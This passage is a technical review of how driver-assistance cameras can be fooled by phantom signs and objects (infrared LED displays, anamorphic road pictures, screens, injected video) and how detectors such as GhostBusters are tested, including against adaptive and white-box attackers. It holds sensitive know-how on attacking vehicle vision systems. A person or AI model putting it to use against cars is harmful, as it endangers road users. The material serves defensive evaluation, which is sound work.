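A camera could look for such a pulse by comparing the separate exposures. In a still scene under steady light, an 8 ms exposure collects eight times as much light as a 1 ms exposure. If a brief pulse falls only within the short exposure and doubles its light, the ratio drops from eight to four. Merging the exposures discards this ratio, so the camera would have to check it first. Movement also changes the ratio at the edges of objects, and flickering LED signs and traffic lights can change it just as a pulse does. A detector would therefore need many recordings of ordinary LED lights to distinguish suspicious mismatches from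 normal ones.

### Near-infrared light

Camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light, with wavelengths of roughly 780 to 1,000 nm. Many car cameras don't filter it out, because it improves their images at night. The red, green and blue filters over the pixels let through different amounts of infrared, so the light appears red, purple or magenta, depending on the sensor.

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) mounted spinning blades fitted with infrared LEDs in front of real signs. The camera's exposure blends the moving lights into a bright disc or two sectors, while people can see the sign through the blades. In five approaches to a 30 km/h speed limit sign, at up to 10 km/h, seven classifiers misread between 23% and 98% of frames.

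The detector looks for colour around overexposed areas, since the disc is white at its centre but magenta at its edge. It finds patches where red, green and blue are all close to their maximum, then examines the pixels around each patch. If more of them have very high red and very high blue values than very high green values, it reports an infrared display.

Kühr and colleagues tested this rule on more than 180,000 images. It produced two false alarms in about 27,000 images without an attack. The TPR varied much more:

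| Infrared display | TPR |
|---|---:|
| 30 cm, stop sign by day | 79.3% |
| 30 cm, stop sign at night | 98.9% |
| 30 cm, 30 km/h sign by day | 78.4% |
| 30 cm, 30 km/h sign at night | 89.1% |
| 20 cm, 30 km/h sign | 55.5% |
| 15 cm portable version | 98.3% |
| 10 cm, 30 km/h sign | 66.3% |

The group says that the detection rate falls for smaller displays, but the 15 cm version was among the easiest to detect and the 20 cm version was the hardest, so something else must also matter, perhaps the exposure. The low false-alarm rate also needs to be tested in traffic, since the clean images showed the same few signs with the LEDs switched off. Brake lights probably wouldn't trigger a false alarm, because their glow is red but not blue, but a pink or magenta shop sign might.

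The rule is based on the colour response of one sensor, the Sony IMX708, and has to be derived again for others. It also depends on the attack using infrared light. When the group built a version with visible LEDs, a blue disc deceived the classifier in every frame at every distance tested. Such a disc would add little red, so the magenta rule would probably miss it.

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* describes an attack that shines an infrared flashlight through a printed transparent film, which leaves a pattern of small squares on a sign. The light raises the red channel most, and the shaded squares keep their normal colour. The paper also tests a detector that counts shapes without using colour. It divides the picture into separate shapes with Segment Anything, a general model for that task, and flags a sign that has too many.

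On static images, a threshold of 22 shapes reduced the attack's success rate to 2.05%, and all clean signs passed. There were only 54 clean images, so one false alarm would have meant a rate of almost 2%. On images taken from a moving car, the best threshold was nine shapes. The attack still succeeded in 25.3% of images, and accuracy on clean signs was 96.6%. Distant signs are small and harder to divide into shapes. A car has to judge the same sign from far away and close up, so the large difference between the two thresholds is a problem. The thresholds also appear to have been chosen using the evaluation images, which would make the results optimistic.

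An optical filter that blocks infrared light avoids these difficulties. Kühr and colleagues compared the same camera model with and without one. Both of their main classifiers misclassified every image taken without the filter and correctly classified every image taken with it. However, the filter worsens the camera's vision in low light, and fitting filters to cars already on the road may be impractical.

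### Electromagnetic interference

A camera sensor turns light into small electrical signals and then converts them into numbers. Electromagnetic waves can induce a voltage in the circuits or wires during this process, and the camera records the extra voltage as if it were light. The resulting noise follows the order in which the sensor reads its pixels. It can continue unbroken from a sign into the sky behind it, and it doesn't grow as the car approaches the sign.

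Interference can also produce horizontal stripes, but they differ from those caused by a flickering lamp. Light from a lamp reflects off the sign, so on the painted sign from the earlier contrast example, the lamp's stripes are 16 times as strong on white as on black. An induced voltage is added after the light has arrived, so its stripes are equally strong on both. Like measuring a projection's contrast, this comparison requires raw sensor data. Many sensors also have a border of covered pixels that receive no light, and a stripe that continues into this border must be electrical.

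The *AD2* result on electromagnetic interference comes from a simulator, so it depends on how closely the simulated noise resembles real sensor noise.

### Objects inserted into the data stream

An attacker with access to the car's internal network can replace part of the video after it leaves the camera, as Peri and Wool did with stop signs and red lights. The attacker can give the inserted sign the right size, position and brightness, but the sign may lack the noise that the camera adds to its images.

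Light arrives in random amounts, so even a plain white surface varies slightly from pixel to pixel. In raw data, the variance σ² of this noise rises with the brightness I:

σ² = a × I + b

Here a and b are constants of the camera at a given setting. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects 1,000 varies by about 32, or 3%. A sign drawn on a computer has no such variation, and shrinking a photograph to a quarter of its width averages 16 pixels into one, which reduces independent noise to a quarter. A detector can therefore compare the noise on a plain part of the sign with the noise on other plain areas of similar brightness. About 1,000 pixels are enough to estimate the noise to within roughly 2%.

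Noise reduction and video compression also remove much of this evidence from real signs. The attacker inserts the sign after the video leaves the camera, so the detector has to check the compressed video that reaches the driver-assistance computer rather than run inside the camera. It therefore needs training on real signs that have passed through the same compression.

The camera could also sign each frame cryptographically, which would expose later changes without any analysis of the picture. But it would also sign a frame containing a lens-flare ghost, and Man and colleagues point out that such authentication cannot stop attacks that alter the data at the source.

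## Testing the detector on spoofing methods it has not seen

A detector that relies on the texture of a wall may miss a sign inserted into the video, because that cue may be absent. An ordinary test set doesn't reveal this weakness, because it contains the same spoofing methods as the training data. The developer has to leave a whole method out of training and then test on it.

### A held-out test protocol

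Researchers in face anti-spoofing, who build detectors for the photographs, videos and masks that people present to face-recognition cameras, already test this way. *Leveraging Intermediate Features of Vision Transformer for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) describes the four tests of the OULU-NPU dataset. The first test holds out a recording session with different lighting and background, the second holds out a type of paper and a type of display, and the third holds out one of six phone cameras. The fourth combines all three.

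For phantoms, a developer could hold out each of these in turn:

- **A surface**, such as every brick wall.
- **A place**, with all its phantoms and real signs.
- **A device type**, such as every single-chip projector.
- **A family of spoofing**, such as every screen or every printed picture.

A final test should combine them, because an attacker may well bring a new method and a new device to a new place.

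The test already described for device types works for every group. The developer trains the detector without the group and, still without it, sets the threshold at an FPR the car can tolerate. The developer then measures the TPR on the group's phantoms and the FPR on real objects from the same sessions. Each round needs a detector trained from scratch, since an older version may already have learned from the group. The developer should also report the number of separate phantoms and real objects. *DIME* (2026), a study of face images, likewise chooses thresholds only on validation data from the training datasets.

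The criterion for choosing the threshold matters too. *DINOFAS* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a face anti-spoofing detector, sets its threshold by maximising Youden's index (TPR − FPR) on validation data. The index is higher at a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% than at a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 0.1%, but a car with the first setting would reject one real sign in 20.

Each group also needs its own FPR. Take the earlier example of bell-curve scores, centred on 0 for real signs and on 4 for phantoms, but with the threshold at 2.9. In a new town, glare from wet roads raises every score by 1:

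| Place (invented figures) | AUC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar town | 0.998 | 86.4% | 0.19% |
| New town | 0.998 | 98.2% | 2.9% |

The detector rejects 15 times as many real signs in the new town, but its AUC stays the same, and its TPR alone would make it look better. Measuring such a low FPR takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.2%, the detector has to accept about 1,500 different real signs without a false alarm.

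### How an average hides a failed family

In this invented example, the developer has held out four families in turn:

| Held-out family | Phantoms | Flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Projection | 600 | 582 | 97% | 0.2% |
| Screen | 250 | 230 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Upright print | 100 | 84 | 84% | 0.2% |
| Anamorphic road picture | 50 | 4 | 8% | 0.2% |
| All phantoms | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0.2% |

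The pooled TPR of 90% is high because most of the test phantoms came from projectors. Giving each family equal weight lowers it to 70%, which makes the detector look mediocre on every family. An attacker using road paint would succeed 92% of the time, which neither average shows.

The four TPRs also come from four different detectors, each trained without one family. The finished detector would be trained on all four families and should do better on each. The held-out results indicate how it might handle a fifth family that nobody has thought of yet, and the 8% TPR suggests it could fail completely.

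### Which signatures each method leaves

A developer can predict some of these failures before filming. In the matrix below, "measured" means someone has tested the signature separately, and the cell also gives the TPR for projected signs at an FPR of zero where one is available. "Yes" and "no" are predictions from physics, and "yes" means the method can leave the signature but may not always do so. A question mark means unknown.

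| Signature | Projection | Screen | Upright print | Anamorphic road picture | Reflection in glass | Inserted into video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size or angle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, over several frames | ? | No |
| Focus | Yes | No | No | No | ? | No |
| Context | Measured: 4.9% | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| Surface | Measured: 79.6% | No | No | ? | Yes | No |
| Light | Measured, but misprinted | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
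| Depth | Measured: 15.0% | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| Moiré | No | Measured on faces at 10 to 40 cm | No | No | Yes, close up | No |
| Flicker | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Visible border | No | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | No |
| Unusual sensor noise | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The last column assumes that the attacker matches the inserted object to the scene, which is fairly easy in software. The matrix omits lens flare and flickering lamps, whose traces depend mainly on the camera.

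Five of the 60 cells are based on measurements, and four of those come from the GhostBusters recordings of projected signs. The other 55 cells are experiments that still need to be run.

The matrix can also help decide which family to hold out first. A detector trained on projections and screens can score well by using wall texture, added light and screen borders. An upright print, such as the road sign hidden in an advertisement in *bAdvertisement*, has only a border, and an anamorphic picture on the road may have none of these cues.

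Depth and changes in size or angle are the only signatures that all four kinds of flat picture can leave. A detector may still not learn to use them if wall texture is easier to learn, which is a good reason to give depth its own expert, as GhostBusters does.

### Anamorphic pictures in the PHANTOM study

*PHANTOM* makes a good test case because its pictures leave so few signatures. It takes photographs of production cars and stretches them along the road so that they look upright from one position. If the camera is at height H, the near edge of the picture is a distance d ahead, and the false object should look h tall, then the picture has to extend a further

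L = d × h/(H − h)

along the road, and its far edge has to be H/(H − h) times as wide as its near edge. For a camera 1.3 m above the road, an object that looks 65 cm tall at 8 m needs a picture 8 m long, and one that looks 1.2 m tall needs 96 m. Since a picture on the road cannot rise above the horizon, it cannot show a car 1.5 m tall at full height, so size could give the phantom away. The higher camera of a lorry would remove that clue.

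A search program tried different distances, widths and heights to find the picture that caused the largest error in YOLOv2, an older object detector. The picture was then placed on a road in the CARLA driving simulator, and a car drove towards it at 20 to 50 mph, using four other object detectors. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector confidently misclassified the picture.

| Object detector | Average success from 3 to 9 m | Peak success begins at |
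|---|---:|---:|
| Faster R-CNN | 71% | 8 m |
| SSD | 54% | 7 m |
| YOLOv5 | 52% | 7 m |
| RetinaNet | 27% | 6 m |

The middle column, labelled AUC in the paper, is unrelated to the AUC of a phantom detector. In the test of different conditions, average success was 71% in sunshine, 63% at night and 56% in rain. The pictures clearly transferred, though unevenly, to object detectors that were not used to design them. RetinaNet's figure may be low partly because it is worse at detecting ordinary objects.

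*PHANTOM* also compared YOLOv5's internal features for a normal picture of a car and its anamorphic version, and found a correlation of about 0.97. A phantom detector that reused these features would have little information to distinguish the two pictures, so it would need evidence from the surrounding road or from motion.

The study discusses several defences, including lidar, radar, motion tracking, agreement between nearby vehicles, and training on examples of the attack, but it tested none of them. It also did not run a phantom detector on its pictures. All its experiments were in simulation, so the effects of worn paint, glossy decals and uneven asphalt remain unknown.

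According to the matrix, the pictures would show no projector light, screen pixels or flicker, and a car is a perfectly plausible thing to find on a road. Motion should expose them, however. Take the 65 cm object above, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and let the car drive 0.5 m closer:

- The near edge of the picture moves 10.8 pixels down the image.
- The far edge, which looks like the top of the object, moves 2.6 pixels.
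- The top of a real object 65 cm tall would move 5.4 pixels.

A difference of almost 3 pixels between two frames should be measurable on a well-lit road. At 30 mph the car covers the last 8 m in 0.6 seconds, or about 18 frames at 30 frames per second, so the software would have several chances to measure it. But GhostBusters' depth expert was trained on projected traffic signs and might not recognise this pattern.

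### Recaptured screens

Experiments on photographs of screens show that a detector can overfit to the display devices in its training data. In *mToFNet*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2022) wanted to catch online sellers who photograph someone else's picture on a screen and present it as a photograph of their own goods. They collected 12,529 colour images of real and displayed objects, each with a depth map from a phone's time-of-flight sensor, which measures distance by timing reflected light. The displayed objects were shown on 16 devices, including monitors, laptops, phones, tablets and two projectors.

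The researchers trained ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, on colour and depth from one device. It classified every test image correctly for that device, but its accuracy fell to 86.67% on devices not used in training. They attribute the drop to moiré patterns, which differ from screen to screen.

A second experiment used colour images alone, cropped without resizing to preserve the moiré:

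| Displays used in training | Accuracy on those displays | Accuracy on unseen displays |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50.0% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 58.6% |
| 8 | 69.8% | 64.8% |
| 15 | 77.4% | 74.7% |

Training on more displays helped a lot. However, the network also did poorly on the displays it was trained on, so the table is weaker evidence that it memorised moiré patterns than the paper suggests. The fall from 100% to 86.67% is better evidence of overfitting.

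Their own detector avoids learning moiré by keeping the colour images of displays out of training. One network learns from the colour and depth of real objects, and another from depth maps of both real objects and displays. Training makes their outputs agree for real objects, so a disagreement indicates a display. After training on one device, the detector reached 96.67% on unseen devices.

Projectors were still harder to detect when the detector was trained on other devices. A detector trained on phones worked well on monitors, laptops and tablets, but one trained on those devices worked less well on phones. A developer who gets good results with projectors held out should therefore also train on projectors and test on the other devices.

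### New datasets and new attack types in face anti-spoofing

Face anti-spoofing has far more data on transfer than phantom detection does. Researchers in that field usually report the mean of two error rates: the share of attacks missed and the share of real faces flagged. This mean is called HTER or ACER depending on the test, and random guessing scores 50%. The table orders recent results by how much the test differs from the training data. The hardest tests are in *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

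| New in the test | Detector | Training data | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Phone camera | DINOFAS | Other cameras in the same dataset | 0.17% |
| Session, paper or display, and camera | DINOFAS | Rest of the same dataset | 2.92% |
| One attack type | DINOFAS | 13 other types in the same dataset | 4.31% |
| Whole dataset | *DIME* | Three other datasets | 5.58% |
| Whole dataset | DINOFAS | Three other datasets | 9.09% |
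| Whole dataset and many attack types | Jiang and colleagues | One other dataset | 22.3% to 22.5% |

OULU-NPU appears twice in this table. DINOFAS had an error of between 0.17% and 2.92% on part of OULU-NPU when it was trained on the rest, and 7.77% on OULU-NPU when it was trained only on three other datasets. Holding out a camera within one set of recordings therefore seems to be a much easier test than using recordings made by somebody else, so a phantom detector should also be tested on recordings made by another team.

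Errors were higher when detectors faced new types of attack. FoundPAD, an earlier face detector, had an error of about 10% in the comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues, where it had trained on three datasets and the attacks were mostly familiar prints and screens. When Jiang and colleagues trained it on one dataset of prints and screens and tested it on masks, make-up and partial disguises as well, its error was 48% to 49%, close to guessing. The smaller amount of training data probably explains part of the difference.

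The error of Jiang and colleagues' own detector on the same test set also varied with its training data, from 10.1% to 29.4%. Training on CASIA-MFSD gave the lowest error. That dataset includes photographs with the eyes cut out, which may have prepared the detector for partial disguises. A single held-out result can therefore depend heavily on whether the training set happens to suit the test.

The averages include high errors on particular attack types, much like the failure in the invented example. DINOFAS's average error of 4.31% on unseen attack types includes 0% for paper masks and 19.62% for novelty glasses. If it flagged no real faces in the glasses test, it missed 39% of the glasses. Another detector in the same comparison had an error of 8.52% on the glasses but 18.88% on cosmetic make-up, where DINOFAS had 6.32%.

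Other tests had worse results. *Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (2025) trained several networks on one dataset and tested them on another, and their accuracy mostly fell to between 35% and 70%. In *InstructFLIP* (2025), a baseline with an AUC of 0.83 had a TPR of only 26.9% at an FPR of 1%. Face studies differ on whether attacks or real faces count as positives, so the 26.9% could be the share of attacks detected or of real faces accepted.

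### Reflected faces in the Ghost Attack

The most recent new method, from *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026), uses Pepper's ghost, a Victorian stage illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden picture into the viewer's line of sight. Fitzsimmons and Czajka photographed one person's face through glass set at a 45-degree angle, which also reflected a second face from a tablet below. They tried this with 100 faces and three face-spoofing detectors, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of real faces.

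| Detector | Passed as real without the reflection | Passed as real with a strong reflection |
|---|---:|---:|
| MobileNetV2 | 94.25% | 96.27% |
| DeepPixBiS | 89.75% | 79.80% |
| DeepFace | 95.00% | 87.60% |

All three detectors let most of the attacks through, but the middle column complicates this result. The reflection made two of the detectors more likely, not less, to flag a face as fake. The "real" faces in that column were also pictures on a laptop screen, which a face-spoofing detector should flag.

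Fitzsimmons and Czajka trained MobileNetV2 and DeepPixBiS on datasets that include attacks with screens, so much of the result may be a failure to recognise a familiar method on an unfamiliar laptop. However, if they set the threshold using the laptop pictures, that choice effectively made the detectors accept those pictures. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence about reflections.

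It did not include road scenes either. They estimated that the glass reflected about 9% of the tablet's light, so a tablet with a brightness of 1,000 nits (candelas per square metre) would produce a reflection of about 90 nits. White paint in sunlight of 18,000 lux has a brightness of about 4,600 nits, so the reflection would hardly show by day. It could be easily visible on a dark street.

### What carries over to road scenes

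The weakness seen in the face results is probably also a concern when testing phantom detectors. Oyama and colleagues found the same weakness in phantom detection when they compared familiar and unfamiliar projectors. There is no obvious reason why a new family of phantoms should be easier to detect than phantoms from a new projector.

The error rates themselves do not carry over from faces to road objects. A face fills most of the picture in these tests, and DINOFAS receives it at 224 × 224 pixels. A road sign 20 m away may be only 30 pixels across, which leaves little fine texture to examine. But a moving car gets a changing view of the object, which a single photograph cannot provide.

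Real objects on the road also vary more than faces. Jeong and colleagues point out that a detector for general objects cannot rely on a common structure, as a face detector can. They tested a leading face anti-spoofing method, with depth maps, on their photographs of goods, and it did no better than ResNet on unseen displays. Traffic signs are somewhat uniform, like faces, because regulations fix their shapes and colours. Pedestrians carrying umbrellas, pushing prams or sitting in wheelchairs vary much more.

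### Adding examples of each new method

The obvious remedy for an unseen spoofing method is to film it and retrain the detector. The display experiment supports this, although even after training on 15 displays, the detector was still wrong one time in four on displays it had not seen.

Simulated training examples are easier to produce than real recordings but less effective. DINOFAS had a mean error of 21.41% on four real datasets when trained only on artificial faces, compared with 9.09% when trained on real recordings. GhostBuster's comparison network was also much less accurate on real stripes than on simulated ones.

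*PHANTOM* correctly argues that training examples could never cover every combination of distance, width and height for anamorphic pictures, but this may matter less than it seems. All these pictures lie flat on the road and move with it, so a detector that learns this motion doesn't need an example of every picture. It would need a great many examples if it learned the colour of the paint instead.

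Jiang and colleagues base their detector on a similar idea, that unseen attacks often combine familiar traces in new ways. The detector learns eight patterns at each of four stages of the network and weights them separately for each image. Removing these patterns raised its error from 10.14% to 26.72% in one test. This result supports combining specialised evidence, as GhostBusters does, but that approach cannot help with an attack whose traces are absent from the training data.

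Once a developer adds a family of spoofing methods to the training data, good results on that family are no longer evidence that the detector works on unseen methods. The developer has to hold out another family and repeat the test.

### Training only on real objects

A one-class detector learns what real objects look like and flags anything different enough. It needs no examples of phantoms for training, so it might also flag phantoms produced by future spoofing methods.

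*Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) tested a detector on 14 attack types from a dataset not used in its training. The detector uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. Training moves one text description close to real faces and moves 12 others, which represent unknown attacks, away from them. The mean error was 18.89%, compared with 30.01% for CoOp, a general training method for CLIP, when its training data also included other types of attack.

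The result is encouraging, but CoOp is a rather weak baseline because it was not designed for face anti-spoofing. The detector also had some information about attacks, since it received ChatGPT's descriptions of typical ones, though no pictures. Its error on individual attack types ranged from 1.53% for mannequins to 40.51% for novelty glasses, on which DINOFAS also did poorly.

One-class training makes detectors less accurate on familiar attacks. Huang, Chong and colleagues (2025) report a mean error of 14.58% for *SLIP*, the lowest among the one-class detectors in their first test. *SLIP* flagged 16.8% of the real faces as fake. On what appears to be the same OULU-NPU test, the detectors compared by Ibrahim and colleagues had errors of 0.60% to 2.64%. *Self-supervised Feature Disentanglement and Augmentation Network for One-class Face Anti-spoofing* (2025) describes the same trade-off,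 in which one-class detectors cope better with unseen attack types but separate real from fake less sharply and are more sensitive to new recording conditions.

A car that rejected one real sign in six would be useless. A one-class detector is most likely to reject real signs that are faded, bent, covered in snow or temporarily mounted at roadworks. It would also miss some phantoms, because it cannot measure any difference between a real sign and one inserted into the video with the right size, place and noise.

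DINOFAS tries to combine the two approaches. It learns one reference point for real faces, and the distance from that point is the spoofing score:

d = ‖z/‖z‖ − c/‖c‖‖

Here z is the list of features for the image and c is the reference point. The distance ranges from 0 to 2. Training moves real faces to within about 0.5 of c and known attacks beyond about 1.6, so an unfamiliar attack should also end up some distance from c.

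The benefit is modest so far. On unseen datasets, the complete DINOFAS had a mean error of 9.09%, compared with 10.85% for the same underlying network with an ordinary two-class output. A version trained with the distance but without the additional objectives did worse than either, at 14.16%.

For a car, a detector trained on recorded phantoms is therefore the better way to decide whether an object is real, provided that the phantom families differ as much as possible. A one-class detector could run alongside it and save unusual objects for engineers to examine. A false alarm would then use some storage and an engineer's time, and a real attack by a new method could supply the first examples for training.

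## Testing the detector against an attacker who adapts to it

A held-out test uses phantoms made by people who were not trying to get past the detector. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and designs the phantom to pass it, often with a familiar method. For example, if the detector looks for signs that are too bright, the attacker can keep the same projector and dim it until the sign looks painted.

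A good score on new spoofing methods is therefore weak evidence about adaptive attacks. Suppose a detector flags 95% of phantoms from an unfamiliar type of screen. An attacker with a copy of the detector can try different pictures, sizes and brightness levels in private, and use only a design that passes. If each design has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of k designs passes is

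1 − 0.95^k

This reaches 90% after 45 designs. An attacker with access to the detector's internals can calculate which changes lower its score instead of guessing.

### White-box attacks on GhostBusters

Nassi and colleagues tested GhostBusters with eight white-box attacks, which assume that the attacker knows the network's structure and all its parameters. The attacker can then calculate how each pixel value affects the score. Take a simple detector that multiplies each value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. Changing every value by at most ε can lower its score by up to

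ε × Σ|wᵢ|

The surface expert's input has 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 values. If the expert were a linear model whose weights had an average size of 0.0001, changing each value by two steps out of 255 could lower the score by 9.8, and a person would hardly notice the change. A neural network is more complicated, but small changes can add up in much the same way.

The group's 2020 paper cites eight standard attacks, which are probably the ones used in the test: the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, DeepFool, NewtonFool, Carlini–Wagner, EAD, JSMA and the adversarial patch. Most make small changes or alter only a few pixels, but the adversarial patch places a conspicuous pattern in one part of the image.

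The committee of experts was more accurate under attack than any single expert, by a margin of more than 50% on average. This could mean percentage points or a relative improvement. If a single expert were 30% accurate, the committee would be above 80% on the first reading but only above 45% on the second. The margin alone doesn't show how often the attacks defeated the committee, and because it is an average, it doesn't show how the committee did against the most successful of the eight attacks.

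The group compared each expert's accuracy alone with its accuracy as part of the committee, which suggests that the attacks targeted one expert at a time. If so, the test measured whether the committee can tolerate one deceived expert while the other three work normally. A stronger attack would target all four experts and the combiner together. Attacks that accounted for every part have defeated other combined defences for image classifiers, including some whose parts seemed to complement each other.

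### Changing a file and changing a projection

Nguyen and colleagues point out that digital attacks such as the fast gradient sign method alter pixels after the camera captures them, while a phantom changes the scene beforehand. A projector cannot make many of the changes that are possible in an image file.

**Resolution.** In the earlier brick-wall example, the sign was 60 pixels across, so the camera supplied 60 × 60 × 3 = 10,800 values. The software stretches these to fill the surface expert's 49,152 inputs. At twice the distance, the camera supplies only 2,700 values. A projected pattern therefore can't set every input separately, as an attack on the file can.

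The attack on the simple detector works because each change matches the weight at its position. If the pattern lands one pixel to the side, many changes fall on the wrong weights and their effects partly cancel out. Blur has a similar effect. The camera's random noise matters less because it tends to average out over thousands of pixels.

The context expert's input leaves out the sign, so a projector that lights only the sign can hardly change that input. An attack on the file can alter the surroundings freely, so it may be a much harder test for the context expert than a real projector would be.

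Park, Vilesov and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, found a similar gap with photographs of screens. They calculated small changes to deceive detectors of AI-generated images, then photographed the altered pictures on a screen. In initial experiments, the changes did not significantly reduce the detectors' accuracy, possibly because fine detail was lost between the screen and the camera.

But a digital test also leaves out options that a physical attacker has, such as choosing another wall, waiting for different light or replacing the projector with a screen. A detector that withstands all eight digital attacks could still fail when the attacker makes one of these changes.

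### The argument from physical constraints

Nassi and colleagues argue that an attacker controls the projected pixels but not the physical properties of the scene. Their argument has a part for each expert:

- **Light:** A phantom gives off more light than a real sign. Sunlight drowns it out by day, and the car's headlights can wash out its details.
- **Surface:** Bricks and leaves distort the picture, which forces the attacker to find a smooth surface.
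- **Context:** Signs stand in predictable places, and few of these offer a smooth surface to project on.
- **Depth:** A pedestrian or vehicle projected onto a flat surface moves with that surface.

An attacker who solves one problem should therefore run into another. A smooth wall, for instance, hides the surface texture but may be an odd place for a sign. The group acknowledges that flatness doesn't make a road sign suspicious, because real signs are flat, and relies on the other experts for signs.

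The argument is convincing for a pedestrian projected onto a rough wall, but much weaker for signs in places that suit the attacker:

| Constraint | Smooth wall by day | Smooth wall at night | Screen on a signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface texture | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Odd position | Weak where real signs hang on walls | Weak, and darkness hides the surroundings | Gone |
| Flatness | Weak for signs | Weak for signs | Gone for signs |
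| Unusual light | Strong in sunshine | Depends on street lamps and headlights | Depends on the screen's brightness |

A phantom sign projected on a smooth wall looks and moves much like a real sign mounted there. Daylight still protects the car, because few projectors are bright enough to be seen in sunlight.

In the ablation from the group's patent application, GhostBusters did almost as well without the surface expert. That result may overstate how well the detector would withstand an adaptive attack, because removing an expert is less harmful than deceiving it.

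Suppose a combiner adds up the experts' scores and flags any total above 2. A phantom on brick gets 4 from the surface expert and 1 from each of the other three, for a total of 7. Without the surface expert, the total is 3, and the combiner still flags the phantom. On a smooth wall, the surface expert might instead give −4, strong evidence for a real sign. The total is then −1, and the combiner does not flag the phantom.

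At night, a weak projector is enough to create a phantom. The patent application adds that driver-assistance systems with several cameras typically accept dimmer phantoms, so an attacker may not need a suspiciously bright one. Headlights could expose the phantom, but dipped beams may barely reach a sign high on a wall. However, GhostBusters was already trained and tested on recordings from night drives.

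**A screen on a signpost.** A screen has its own smooth surface, so an attacker can put the phantom in a position that fits the context without having to find a smooth surface there. The screen also stands in front of the background and moves against it as a real sign does, so there is nothing unusual for the depth expert to detect. Light is the only one of the four aspects that can still reveal the phantom.

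A 1,000-nit screen is as bright as white paint in about 3,900 lux. It would look too dim in full sun but could match a painted sign on a dull day. At night, the coating on most real signs reflects headlight beams back towards the car, so a sign brightens as the car's lights reach it. An ordinary screen doesn't, but neither do genuine electronic speed-limit signs, which the detector has to accept.

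An attacker who can mount a screen on a post could also put up an ordinary fake sign, which a phantom detector should accept because it is a real object. The screen's advantage is that it can show the false sign for half a second and then return to something harmless.

Some of the constraints are also less firm than the argument assumes. A projector can partly even out a wall's colours by casting less light on the paler parts, but it cannot darken pale mortar that shows through the black digits of a projected sign, so a detector could look for texture there first. A projector can also play a video in which the phantom moves relative to the wall. To imitate depth, this movement would have to match the approach of a particular car, so the attacker would have to track the car, as GhostStripe does.

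### Compensating for the traces of a screen

A camera that cryptographically signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a fake picture on a screen, so recapture detectors look for moiré, colour shifts and other traces of the screen. *Chimera* is the clearest evidence that attackers can learn these traces and compensate for them.

Park and colleagues built software that learns how a particular screen and camera change a picture, then adjusts new pictures in advance to offset those changes. They did not tailor it to any one detector. In tests with a laptop screen and a phone camera, three recapture detectors recognised 81% to 96% of the photographs when the displayed fakes were unadjusted, but only 5% to 47% when they were adjusted.

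The detectors also flagged between 8% and 17% of genuine photographs as fake. A threshold strict enough for driving would have lowered those rates but would probably have let even more fakes through.

The software was fitted to pictures of cats, horses and churches, but it also worked on 2,000 artificial faces, lowering detection by 12 to 53 percentage points across six versions of the detectors. This suggests that it had learned more about the screen and camera than about the subjects of the pictures.

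Requiring photographs to also pass a detector of AI-generated images helped. Under 1% of fakes passed both checks without compensation, and at most about 14% passed with it. However, an attacker who can test pictures in advance needs only one that passes.

The experiment also showed that reducing false alarms can make a detector weaker against attacks. The recapture detectors tended to flag any blurred photograph, so the researchers added blurred examples to the training data, which generally made the compensated fakes harder to detect. A phantom detector could have the same problem if its developer trains it to accept dirty, faded or badly lit signs.

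Conditions on the road are harder for the attacker. Park and colleagues controlled both the camera and the screen, kept them in fixed positions and needed at least several hundred photographs to fit the software. A roadside attacker doesn't control the car's camera, and the distance between the camera and the screen changes in every frame. However, the attacker could buy the same model of car and practise with it. At driving distances, many screens also leave no visible moiré for the attacker to compensate for.

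A detector retrained on compensated pictures recognised others from the same screen but failed on pictures from a different screen. Park and colleagues suggest measuring depth with several cameras or lidar, because compensation cannot give a flat screen the shape of a real scene. They did not test this, and for the reasons above it would help more with phantom pedestrians than with phantom signs.

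### Requirements for a physical adaptive test

A convincing test has to attack the whole system through the same steps as a real phantom. In the colour model used earlier, the light reaching the camera depends on the projected picture z, the surface V and the background b. If C_t stands for the camera's processing at moment t, including its distance, exposure and blur, the recorded frame is

x_t = C_t(V × z + b)

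The attack succeeds if the object detector detects the sign in x_t and the phantom detector's score stays below its threshold. The tester should look for a picture that meets both conditions at many values of t, because a picture that works at 20 m may fail at 15 m. For the depth expert, the model also has to produce pairs of consecutive frames.

All four experts should receive inputs made from the same simulated frames. If the tester alters each expert's input separately, the four inputs may be ones that no single scene could produce together. The surface and light experts, for example, use the same crop, so a change that helps the attacker against one may hurt the attacker against the other.

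The rest of the test depends on real recordings:

- **Check the model.** Before relying on simulated frames, the tester compares them with recordings of the same pictures on the same surfaces. A poor model would produce weak attacks and make the detector look strong.
- **Check the attack.** The tester also runs it on image files with no limit on the changes. If it still cannot deceive the detector, the fault probably lies in the attack.
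- **Give the attacker realistic choices.** These include the surface, position, device, brightness and duration, as well as the picture itself. The report should state what the attacker knows about the detector and how many attempts were necessary.
- **Record an ordinary phantom alongside the adapted one.** Using the same place and session for both shows how much the adaptation contributed.
- **Repeat the approach.** If an adapted phantom fails in ten independent approaches, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.
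- **Attack the detector again after retraining.** The new attack should be designed against the retrained detector and should include a screen or projector that was not used in the retraining.

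## Setting the alarm threshold and adding independent checks

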